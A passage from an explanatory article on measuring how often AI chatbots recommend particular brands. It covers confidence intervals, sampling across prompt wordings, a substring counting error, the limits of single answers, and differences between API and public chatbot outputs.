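Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. Comparisons over time are less precise because both measurements contain noise. If a brand appears in 30 of 100 runs one month and 40 of 100 the next, the estimated increase is 10 points, but the confidence interval extends from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 23.

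These intervals apply to one wording. Suppose the brand's average rate over all the ways people phrase the request is 30%, but its rate for individual wordings varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. If an auditor runs one randomly chosen wording 100 times, the estimate of the overall average has a standard error of about 20 points. Splitting the same 100 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces the error to 7.5 points, and using a different wording for each run reduces it to 4.6.

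An audit doesn't need to cover every possible wording of a request, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents because the country is larger. This weakens Jack and colleagues' argument that, because people can phrase a request in so many ways, larger sets of prompts are unlikely to fix brand tracking. The wordings do need to represent what people ask, and a researcher's own paraphrases may not. The 142 prompts that volunteers wrote about headphones are a better model.

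Repeating an audit can't correct a counting error. Żatuchin's original program searched for "ey" anywhere in an answer, including inside "they" and "key", and counted the consulting firm EY as appearing in 2,912 answers. A stricter search found it in 437.

### What one answer can show

A user can't tell from one recommendation whether the assistant usually suggests that product. A confident tone is a poor guide to how consistent the recommendations are. In the product audit, ChatGPT stated a personal preference far more often than the other two systems, but its lists changed the most. Asking again in new conversations gives a better indication. A product that the assistant names in 90% of answers will appear in all of three independent answers 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a product it names in 30%. Repetition shows how strongly the assistant favors a product, but not whether the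 product is good.

A seller can infer even less from an answer that leaves out its brand. A brand that appears in 60% of answers is still missing from two in five. Ten answers in a row without the brand would be fairly strong evidence against a rate above 26%, but not against a rate of 20%.

An auditor can use one saved answer to prove that a system made a particular claim or recommendation, which may be enough to investigate a misleading statement. Showing a systematic bias towards a company requires measuring how often the system favours it across many answers. Such audits have become more important in the European Union because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it subject to independent audits.

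APIs make repeated tests easier, but they may not reproduce what consumers see. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to a public chatbot and the same company's API moments apart, the websites shown with the answers overlapped by only 12% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. They didn't compare the recommended products in the same way, so the API might still suggest similar products from different sources. Before relying on an API, an auditor should compare its recommendations with the public chatbot's on a sample of questions, and check whether the two differ more than the public chatbot's own answers do between reruns.
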